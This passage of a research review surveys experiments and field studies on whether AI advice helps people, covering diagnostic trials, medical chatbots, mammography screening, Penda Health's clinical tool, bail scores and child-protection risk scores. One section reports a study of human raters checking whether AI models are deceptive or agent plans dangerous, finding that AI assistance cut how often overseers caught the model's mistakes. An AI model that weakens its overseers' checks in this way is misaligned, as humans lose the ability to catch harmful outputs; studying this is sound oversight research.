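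For each case, a physician listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed next steps. Graders awarded points for all of this, so the scores are not percentages of correct diagnoses. The comparison group could use Google and UpToDate, a clinical reference work. GPT-4's own score came from only three runs through the six cases. The researchers had refined the prompt for those runs, whereas the physicians wrote their own, so some of the gap between GPT-4 and the physicians who used it may come from the difference in prompts.

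*Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this explanation is plausible but untested. The same is true of the alternatives, such as physicians sticking to their first ideas or dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted them. GPT-4 lost some points, but the trial's main averages don't show what physicians did when its advice was poor.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) reused the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. The model made its own assessment, compared it with the physician's, and set out where the two agreed and disagreed. One group of physicians could consult the AI from the start, while the other answered first using conventional resources and then saw the AI's opinion.

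Physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who consulted it second scored 75% before seeing the AI and 82% afterward. The preprint gives inconsistent scores for the AI alone, ranging from 87% to 90%. The difference between the AI and the physicians using it could be due to chance, but the comparison included only 30 AI answers, so it is weak evidence that they were equally good.

The trial randomly assigned physicians to two ways of using AI. The second group improved from 75% to 82%, but the gain can't be credited to the advice alone, because those physicians also got a second look at the case and no group got a second look without advice. Comparing the first group's 85% with the second group's initial 75% is fairer, because it compares randomly assigned groups. Even so, physicians who know that help is coming may try less hard on their first attempt, which would lower the 75%.

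The AI sometimes made answers worse. In the second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (about 8%). Most of the drops were a single point, and the preprint includes no estimate of how many would have hurt a patient.

The AI's second opinion was also less independent than it looked. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer. But in a sample of cases, its output included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. A physician who takes the model's agreement as confirmation may be getting their own answer back. Such copying also makes the physician's and the model's mistakes more alike, which lowers the team's maximum possible gain.

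Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over Goh's trial to the collaborative design. They could be right, but their participants had more experience with language models than Goh's, and a facilitator showed them how to paste the entire case into the system. A conventional chatbot might also have done better under those conditions.

The simulated consultations that Cusacovich and colleagues studied were closer to practice in one respect, because the AI received only the information that came up in the conversation between doctor and patient. As reported earlier, the doctors' list included a correct diagnosis 12.3 points more often with the AI (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was correct 9.2 points more often, but the true gain could be zero. Consultations took about 11% longer with the AI.

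In this trial, the AI's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations. The researchers also scored the AI alone and could not distinguish its accuracy from that of the assisted doctors, so the trial shows probable augmentation but gives no evidence of complementarity.

The main reason for caution is that doctors without the AI weren't allowed to look anything up, whereas doctors in the other two trials were. The 12-point gain is therefore over doctors working from memory, and the gain over doctors with a reference work could be much smaller.

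The researchers also report that the AI raised performance by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points on the easiest quarter. The analysis can't establish that advice helps on hard cases and harms on easy ones, because the researchers counted a case as hard if the unaided doctors did badly on it, and each case had only about three unaided consultations. Chance could therefore make a case look hard and the AI look helpful, or make a case look easy and the AI look harmful. The researchers treat the result as a hypothesis.

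### When the user has to describe the problem

In the vignette trials, somebody had already gathered and summarised the relevant facts. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when users must decide what to tell the model. In the study, 1,298 British adults read medical scenarios and were asked to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

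When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. The control group, who didn't use a chatbot, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with the people who did, and were about equally good at choosing what to do.

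The transcripts show that accuracy was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their performance with the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, many users left a model's correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that users finally listed, 39% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

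Some of the failures were model errors. For example, two users sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Simulated users would make such tests cheaper, so Bean and colleagues tried replacing the participants with language models. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly predicted where real people would struggle. This is a warning for developers who test medical chatbots that way. It applies less directly to the trial by Cusacovich and colleagues, which used simulated patients but real doctors.

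The participants in Bean's study weren't ill, and the models it tested are now old. A newer model might ask better questions. But a higher score on medical exam questions would be poor evidence that it does, because the researchers found that the models' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using them.

### When the advice is wrong

An experiment in which the advice is always right can't detect over-reliance. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes one such study, in which 121 clinicians judged possible cases of strep throat remotely. The AI improved their predictions, but the researchers had set it up to give correct advice, so anything that increased reliance was bound to look good. (The clinicians still didn't fully trust it. They ordered more confirmatory tests for negative cases than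 they did with a familiar scoring rule.)

In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used a real face-recognition program, including its mistakes. Participants saw two photographs and decided whether they showed the same person, as a border officer does with a passport. The program was right on about 93% of pairs.

In the first of three experiments, 94 participants judged some pairs without help and others with the program's answer. They were more accurate with the program's answer, but still less accurate on average than the program alone. Telling them the program was 95% or 70% accurate made no reliable difference to their performance. When the program was wrong, participants were about 19 points less accurate than when it was right, and less accurate than their unaided average.

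Those last comparisons probably exaggerate the harm. Pairs of photographs that the program misjudges may also be harder for people, and only 14 pairs had wrong advice. Individual accuracy also varied around the group average, and without any advice, 30 of the 94 participants were more accurate than the program.

In the third experiment, the researchers added a percentage showing how similar the program rated the two faces. Overall accuracy rose by about one point. The improvement came only on pairs where the program was right, so the percentage did not help people catch its mistakes. In the second experiment, participants were better at confirming a match than at noticing that two photographs showed different people, which is how border staff would catch an impostor.

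Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, studied this problem on a much larger scale, collecting 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. For many items, raters checked the behaviour of AI systems, judging, for example, whether a model was being deceptive or whether a plan for an automated agent was dangerous. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as a committee decision.

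Unassisted committees were right on 62.5% of items and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Only the committee was right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would have given 78.0%, a potential gain of 12.7 points over Sonnet. The potential gain from pairing Sonnet with Google's Gemini was smaller, because the two models' mistakes overlapped more than a model's and a person's did.

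People and AI performed almost equally well partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They excluded datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, since these left people little room to contribute. On some of the excluded tasks, models were right more than 95% of the time. The potential gain is real for this collection of datasets, but it isn't an estimate of what people could add to AI oversight in general.

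Shi and colleagues tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered three candidate answers with reasons, in random order and without showing its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about, and left the rest to the rater.

| | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Task split up by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| Committee without assistance | 62.5% | 62.5% |
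| Committee with assistance | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Change on items the AI got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |
| Committee accuracy on items the AI got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but assisted committees were right much less often on the items where the AI was wrong, the only items where a human overseer can improve on it. With Sonnet's candidate answers, the share of all items on which the committee could correct the model fell from 12.7% to about 7%. On dangerous plans, where a mistake means approving something harmful, committee accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with the candidate answers and to 84.9% with the split tasks.

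Offering raters alternative answers didn't protect them from the model's mistakes. On the lie-detection dataset, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time. They didn't know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. Perhaps the wrong answer came with more convincing reasons. Splitting up tasks was meant to leave the uncertain parts to people, but on one large dataset Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

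These comparisons are observational. The researchers recruited people for each condition through separate studies in July and August 2026, and their records don't establish that anyone was assigned at random, so the assisted raters may have differed from the unassisted ones in skill or care. Shi and colleagues also describe data problems that could easily have misled them. On one dataset, assistance looked harmful until they corrected for the unassisted committees having more voters. The drop in caught errors is large and appears with both methods, so assistance is a reasonable explanation, but only a randomised experiment could show that it caused the drop.

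The researchers also found no reliable way to combine the answers after collecting them. They tested rules that chose between the person's answer and the AI's, mostly by comparing confidence, in 260 configurations. Even the best-performing rule for each configuration scored, on average, 0.3 points below the better of the person or the AI alone.

### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how often the advice is wrong. Let $q$ be the share of cases that the AI gets right, $G$ the amount by which assistance raises people's accuracy on those cases, and $L$ the amount by which it lowers their accuracy on the rest. Then

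$$\text{Team} - \text{Person} = qG - (1-q)L$$

For the candidate answers in the study by Shi and colleagues, this gives $0.653 \times 7.3 - 0.347 \times 16.1$, or a loss of 0.8 points. If people had reacted the same way to an AI that was right on more than 69% of items, the assistance would have raised their overall accuracy. For the split tasks, the break-even point is about 56%, which Gemini exceeded. People's reactions would probably change with the AI's accuracy, so these thresholds are only illustrations. But they show how two experiments could produce opposite results on whether advice helps, even if people reacted to it in the same way in both.

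The strep-throat study had $q = 1$ and measured only $G$. The face-matching program had a $q$ of about 0.93, so even a large $L$ hardly affected the average. Studies of safety-critical uses should report $L$ separately, because the cases it covers may cause the most harm.

The comparison group matters just as much. Cusacovich's doctors had to rely on memory, Goh's could search the medical literature, and Bean's participants could search the internet. An AI that adds 12 points when doctors rely on memory might add very little when they can search the literature. All three comparisons are valid, but a hospital should care most about the one closest to what its staff do now.

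Advice has more room to help people who know less. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students, in which 77.5% of answers given with a language model had the correct leading diagnosis, compared with 32.4% of those given without one. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model got the diagnosis and none of the others did. The gain was far larger than in any of the trials with qualified doctors. But students who copied the model's answers without understanding them would have shown the same gain, so the result is better evidence that the model was good at diagnosis than that the students' judgement improved.

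This also explains how the meta-analysis can be both encouraging and discouraging. When the AI was stronger than the person, people with AI advice had an especially large gain over unaided people (g = 0.74), but they also did much worse than the AI alone. The comparison with unaided people shows whether advice helps, but deciding whether to keep a person involved at all requires the comparison with the AI alone.

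Finally, good advice is easier to use in some tasks than in others. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians planned patients' care in five written cases. Half of the physicians worked with GPT-4 and half with only conventional resources. The review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case. The same family of model produced no clear benefit for diagnosis in Goh's trial. One possible reason is that a care plan has many parts, so physicians can add a good suggestion without giving up their own ideas, whereas accepting a different diagnosis means admitting that the first one was wrong. The two trials also differed in their scoring and in the information they gave physicians, and either difference could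 explain the contrast.

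## Do the gains appear in hospitals, courts and child-protection offices?

In most of those experiments, nobody's treatment depended on the answer. Studies of systems in everyday use can track whether a cancer turns up later, a patient recovers, or a released defendant is arrested again. But these studies are harder to interpret, because an organisation that adopts an AI system usually changes other things at the same time.

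### Breast screening

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's screening programme, although most of the women are healthy and breast radiologists are scarce. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to screening in which an AI system determined how many radiologists read each mammogram.

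In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, a system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they first read the images unmarked and then saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They were instructed to recall the riskiest 1% of women for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

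Besides advising radiologists, the AI removed the second reader from most examinations, and for the riskiest 1% it came close to making the decision. The MASAI trial compares two ways of running a screening programme. It can't show how much AI advice improves a radiologist's reading of a mammogram, because the control group had two radiologists and no AI.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis that *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises.

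| | AI-supported | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive, so they were the trial's main outcome. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more of them in return for saving radiologists' time. The AI group had 12% fewer, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, just within the limit.

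Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", 82 compared with 93. The count is right, but a difference of 11 could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that the new procedure was not much worse than two radiologists and cut the number of readings by 44%.

Sensitivity rose mostly because screening found more cancers, and less because fewer appeared later. For every 1,000 women, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Some of the remaining extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them sooner may have helped. Others may have been so slow-growing that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The interval cancers in the AI group included fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes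 (43 against 59), which is tentative evidence that early detection was useful. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

A better model might not find many more of the cancers that radiologists miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared an older and a newer version of a commercial system on past examinations. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds.

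### When radiologists choose whether to use the AI

In PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, two radiologists still read each examination. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that the AI software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

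The comparison had a serious flaw because the radiologists chose, for each examination, whether to use the AI-supported viewer. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because that software had better tools for difficult cases. The comparison group therefore contained a disproportionate share of suspicious examinations.

The researchers discovered this while collecting data and changed their analysis. They weighted the examinations so that the two groups matched on which radiologists had read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal.

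| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment more than doubles the gain in cancers found and turns a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. It may well be correct, since the method estimated an effect close to zero (0.8%) when the researchers tested it on a comparison the AI could not have affected. But the uncertainty in that estimate ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the main result, a 17.6% increase in detection, could still be moderately biased. The paper's listed affiliations include Vara, which makes the system.

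More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

The safety net showed radiologists 2,233 alerts after they had cleared an examination. They changed their minds on 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Nobody could yet tell how many of those rejections were right, because a woman who isn't recalled gets no further tests. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal.

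The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Those 20 cancers would have gone undetected, but compared with screening without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower and detection still 16.7% higher. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read the remaining examinations as they did in the study, when most of the examinations they read were normal.

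### Fewer documented errors, similar patient outcomes

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit. A green mark means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing but can then ignore.

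Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. Doctors who didn't know which officers had it then rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. During the main study period, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Going by the published figures, the doctors found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

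OpenAI funded the study, helped analyze and report it, and selected the doctors who rated the notes. Seven of the authors worked there. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much this could have influenced the results, but an independent replication would be worth more than a second study by the same team.

A bigger problem is that the doctors rated notes without seeing the patients. AI Consult prompts officers for missing details, and by the end of the study their notes were about a fifth longer than their colleagues'. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking, but officers may have asked better questions or may just have recorded more of what they already asked. Two doctors rating the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid relying on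 notes by having on-site physicians at two Nigerian clinics examine and treat the same patients, and by using laboratory tests for common conditions.

Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of Penda patients seen by clinicians with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer. Patients' behaviour wasn't a reliable guide to the quality of care either. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they had got the prescription they wanted.

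In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics in 2025. The main measure was patient outcomes, with experts judging whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. None of the first study's OpenAI authors co-wrote the paper, though three of its Penda authors did. The medical news site ReachMD gives failure rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better notes and clinical decisions, the same pattern as in the first study.

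The trial was too small to rule out that better decisions helped patients. If the patients were split evenly, there were only about 100 treatment failures in each group. A rough calculation puts the tool's true effect anywhere between 0.4 percentage points fewer failures and 0.8 points more, and the range is wider still if patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. If the tool reduced treatment failures by 16%, matching the earlier fall in diagnostic errors, a trial would need about 55,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it, nearly six times as many as this one had.

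Most people who visit a primary-care clinic get better whatever the clinician does, so a tool could help a few patients a great deal and barely change the average outcome. One Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) about a child she would have sent home if AI Consult hadn't prompted her to look again. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. We can't tell from her account how often this happens, but a 14-day failure rate could easily miss this kind of benefit.

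### The same tool before and after coaching

In the first month of the Penda study, AI Consult reduced treatment errors by only an estimated 4%, which could be chance. Officers who could see the tool's red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as officers for whom the system logged the warnings without showing them.

One patient that month was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The AI produced several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but the infant died. Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen the warnings, because the software wasn't yet displaying red warnings reliably. In its review, Penda concluded that following the advice would probably have prevented or reduced the harm.

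Penda then made the tool faster, coached the officers and showed each of them how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with colleagues'. That rate fell to about 20% of visits but stayed near 40% in the comparison group, and treatment errors were now 13% lower with the tool. The model was GPT-4o throughout. Officers also spent longer with patients, a median of 16 minutes compared with 13, and the extra time might reduce errors by itself.

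Pressing officers to resolve warnings helps only to the extent that the warnings are correct. The doctors' ratings suggest that the warnings were informative but often missed errors. Doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment warning, and in 34% of those that ended in green, which the AI had approved. The study doesn't separate the effect of correct warnings from the effect of wrong ones, so it can't show whether coaching also made officers more likely to follow bad advice.

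### The missing outcomes of detained defendants

Some of the alerts that German radiologists rejected can be checked later, because a missed cancer usually becomes apparent. In court, the outcome needed to check a decision may never be known. American judges decide soon after an arrest whether a defendant can go home before trial, and many receive a score estimating how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit a new offence. If the judge detains someone, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

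A method is biased against human decision-makers if it fills the gap by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because it ignores information that the judge had and the score did not include. Suppose a defendant with a low score threatens a witness in the courtroom, and the judge detains him. Most released defendants with his score stayed out of trouble, so the calculation counts his detention as a mistake, without accounting for the threat. In *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making to Investigate Human-ML Complementarity*, Rastogi, Liu and colleagues treat such extra information as one of the main reasons a person might improve on a model.

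In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on the defendant's age and criminal history. Imai, Jiang and colleagues found that providing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards (*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, 2023).

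Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues later used the trial to test whether the score made decisions more accurate (*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*). They counted as mistakes both releasing someone without cash bail who then got into trouble and requiring bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The second kind of mistake can't be observed in any single case, but random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike enough to compare their totals.

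Here is a simplified example with invented numbers, in which every defendant is either released or detained.

| Of 100 defendants | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved | 56 | 60 |
| Released and got into trouble | 14 | 15 |
| Detained | 30 | 25 |

Let $N$ be the number in each group who would behave if released. Nobody knows $N$, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups. The judge alone needlessly detains $N - 56$ people, and the judge with the score needlessly detains $N - 60$. Adding the mistaken releases gives

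$$\text{Judge alone} = 14 + (N - 56) = N - 42$$

$$\text{Judge with score} = 15 + (N - 60) = N - 45$$

The score therefore prevents three mistakes per 100 defendants, whatever $N$ is. This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but the same subtraction works if a court weights them differently.

This method can't evaluate the score on its own, because following the score alone might mean releasing people whom every judge in the trial detained. For that comparison, the researchers calculated the range of results consistent with the data. They found that giving the judge the score did not improve accuracy, and that following the score alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's.

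In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

In place of an experiment, this study used the fact that courts assigned cases to judges more or less by chance, and some judges released far more people than others. Suppose, for illustration, that defendants with a given score get into trouble 10% of the time under a judge who releases half of them, and 14% of the time under one who releases 90%. The trend suggests a rate of about 15% if everyone were released. The method avoids assuming that detained people resemble released ones, but it assumes that the trend continues beyond the release rates of actual judges.

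The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they come from different courts and scoring systems and measure success differently. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same proportion of defendants. In the Wisconsin comparison, the score could recommend bail more or less often than the judge imposed it, so it could do worse than the judge by being too strict, even if it ranked defendants well.

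In designing a court's procedures, the variation between judges matters more than the average. Barring all judges from overriding the algorithm would prevent many bad overrides, but also the good ones made by the best tenth of judges. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the better judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, while the others overreacted to striking events. So judges can meet the condition for human correction if they know something the model doesn't, but the freedom to disagree isn't enough by itself.

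### Child-protection workers who did not copy the score

Workers who answer child-abuse hotlines decide which reports to investigate. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they use a score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. For a time, a technical fault corrupted some of its inputs, and the workers saw wrong scores without being told. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied how the workers responded to those scores.

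The researchers could recalculate what each score should have been and compare it with the one displayed. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even if it was high enough that declining to investigate required a supervisor's approval. The tool had changed their decisions overall, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

The study avoids selective labels by not using outcomes. It judges the workers against the corrected score, so nobody needs to know what later happened to the child, but this narrows the conclusion. The workers could hear the caller and look at the family's records, so they had a fair chance of noticing that a score didn't fit. A score that is wrong even though all its inputs are correct may be much harder to spot, and the study of this fault doesn't test whether workers would spot such an error.

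In a field experiment described in *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills randomly varied whether child-protection workers could see an algorithm's risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. Fewer children later went to hospital with injuries when workers could see the score. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so the outcome is still measured when a worker decides against an investigation. It is also independent of the agency, whereas many child-protection scores predict something the agency itself decides, such as removing a child from home. Such a score can predict the agency's habits well without predicting harm well.

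The workers didn't get these results by investigating the high-scoring children and leaving the low-scoring ones alone. Perhaps the score gave them more time to think about the allegation itself by summarising the family's history. They may also have looked again at cases where the score clashed with their first impression. The size of the benefit is uncertain because serious injuries are rare and not all of them come from abuse. A single experiment also can't show that other agencies would get the same results.

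If the benefit is real, though, a manager who judged the tool by how often workers agreed with it would have missed the benefit. Penda's managers tracked unresolved warnings, which is close to that measure. It seems to have worked in their clinics, probably because the red warnings were usually sound and the officers had less training than the doctors who rated the warnings. In child protection, the workers had information that the score lacked, and getting them to agree with the score more often could have meant losing that information.

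### What everyday use adds to the laboratory results

Laboratory studies may underestimate people for the same reason. Rastogi and colleagues object that some experiments prevent the person from knowing anything the model doesn't, for instance by giving both the same information, and that others recruit untrained online workers for tasks that need an expert. People in such experiments can add little beyond a second opinion on the same facts. A judge who can question the defendant or a hotline worker who can ask the caller what happened is in a better position. The average laboratory result, in which the team does worse than the better of its two members, may therefore understate how well teams do in some workplaces. The Angelova study is a reason for caution, since the judges had all those advantages and most of them still made bad overrides.

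Field studies are much worse at showing which part of a system produced a gain. MASAI changed the number of readers, the information they had and the instructions for high-risk cases. Separating the effects of these changes would take more groups, such as one in which the AI only chose how many radiologists read each mammogram and another in which two radiologists always read it with the AI's marks. Each extra group would need tens of thousands of women, because interval cancers affect fewer than 2 in 1,000. Penda's coaching presents the same problem on a smaller scale, because no clinic got the coaching without the tool.

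These studies also rarely measure how the AI performs alone. MASAI, for example, doesn't show whether the radiologist improved on the software for the nine in ten women whose mammograms were read by only one radiologist. Of the studies above, only the Wisconsin analysis estimates how the person, the AI and the two together would each perform on the same cases, and its estimate for the AI is a range.

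## Why do people accept wrong advice and reject right advice?

When a person and an AI system disagree, the person has to work out which of them is wrong, usually without any way of checking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *appropriate reliance* as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. People can fail at this because they can't tell the two apart, or because they are so inclined to accept or reject the system's advice that their ability to tell the two apart hardly affects what they do.

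### Two separate faults

Signal detection theory measures these faults separately. Engineers and psychologists developed it to describe how people detect a faint signal in noise, such as an aircraft on a radar screen. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) builds a model of advice-taking on that idea.

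Suppose each recommendation strikes the user as more or less convincing, and the user accepts any that pass a certain threshold. Right recommendations are more convincing on average than wrong ones, and the gap between the averages is the user's discrimination, $d'$. (Here it is the person who tells right answers from wrong ones, not the model's confidence score.) The position of the threshold is the response bias, $c$. At zero the user has no leaning, above zero they lean against advice, and below zero they lean towards it. If $H$ is the share of right advice that the user accepts and $F$ the share of wrong advice, then

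$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1.

The table shows four users who each receive 100 right and 100 wrong recommendations that conflict with their own view.

| User | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans against advice ($d'=1$, $c=0.5$) | 50 | 16 | 66 |
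| No leaning ($d'=1$, $c=0$) | 31 | 31 | 62 |
| Leans towards advice ($d'=1$, $c=-0.5$) | 16 | 50 | 66 |
| Better discrimination ($d'=2$, $c=0$) | 16 | 16 | 32 |

A user who goes from leaning against advice to leaning towards it rejects right advice 34 fewer times but accepts wrong advice 34 more times. Doubling discrimination, the user's ability to tell right advice from wrong, roughly halves both kinds of mistake.

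Having no leaning is best here only because right and wrong advice are equally common. If the AI is right in 300 of 400 disagreements, the user with no leaning makes 123 mistakes and the one who leans towards advice makes 98. In general, if the AI is right in a share $r$ of disagreements, the best threshold is

$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{(1-r)\,K_{\text{accept}}}{r\,K_{\text{reject}}}$$

where $K_{\text{accept}}$ is the cost of accepting wrong advice and $K_{\text{reject}}$ the cost of rejecting right advice. With equal costs, the ideal leaning in this example gives 89 mistakes, hardly better than the 100 that come from accepting everything. If accepting wrong advice costs three times as much as rejecting right advice, the best policy is to have no leaning again.

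The faults combined differently in two of the clinical studies by Campagner and colleagues. When the AI disagreed with them, the knee radiologists accepted 16% of its right advice and 9% of its wrong advice, which gives a discrimination of about 0.3 and a strong leaning against advice ($c$ of about 1.2). The endoscopists diagnosing bowel lesions accepted 77% of the right advice and 36% of the wrong advice, which gives a discrimination of about 1.1 and almost no leaning. If the knee radiologists had lost their leaning, their accuracy would have risen from 77% to about 80%, the same as the AI's. To do better than the AI, they would have needed better discrimination.

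Berger and colleagues found both faults in ten datasets. When advice contradicted people's own judgment, they accepted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The remedy differed between tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone, and the AI was right 87% of the time, so they could have gained a lot just by accepting more advice. People judging whether book reviews were positive were right 88% of the time, against the AI's 84%, and had almost no leaning toward accepting or rejecting advice. Changing how much advice they accepted wouldn't have helped.

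*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person using a system to help detect a signal should have two thresholds for deciding that the signal is present. They should require less evidence after an alert and more when there is no alert. How much the thresholds should differ depends on how good the system is, which is hard to know.

### When people stop looking

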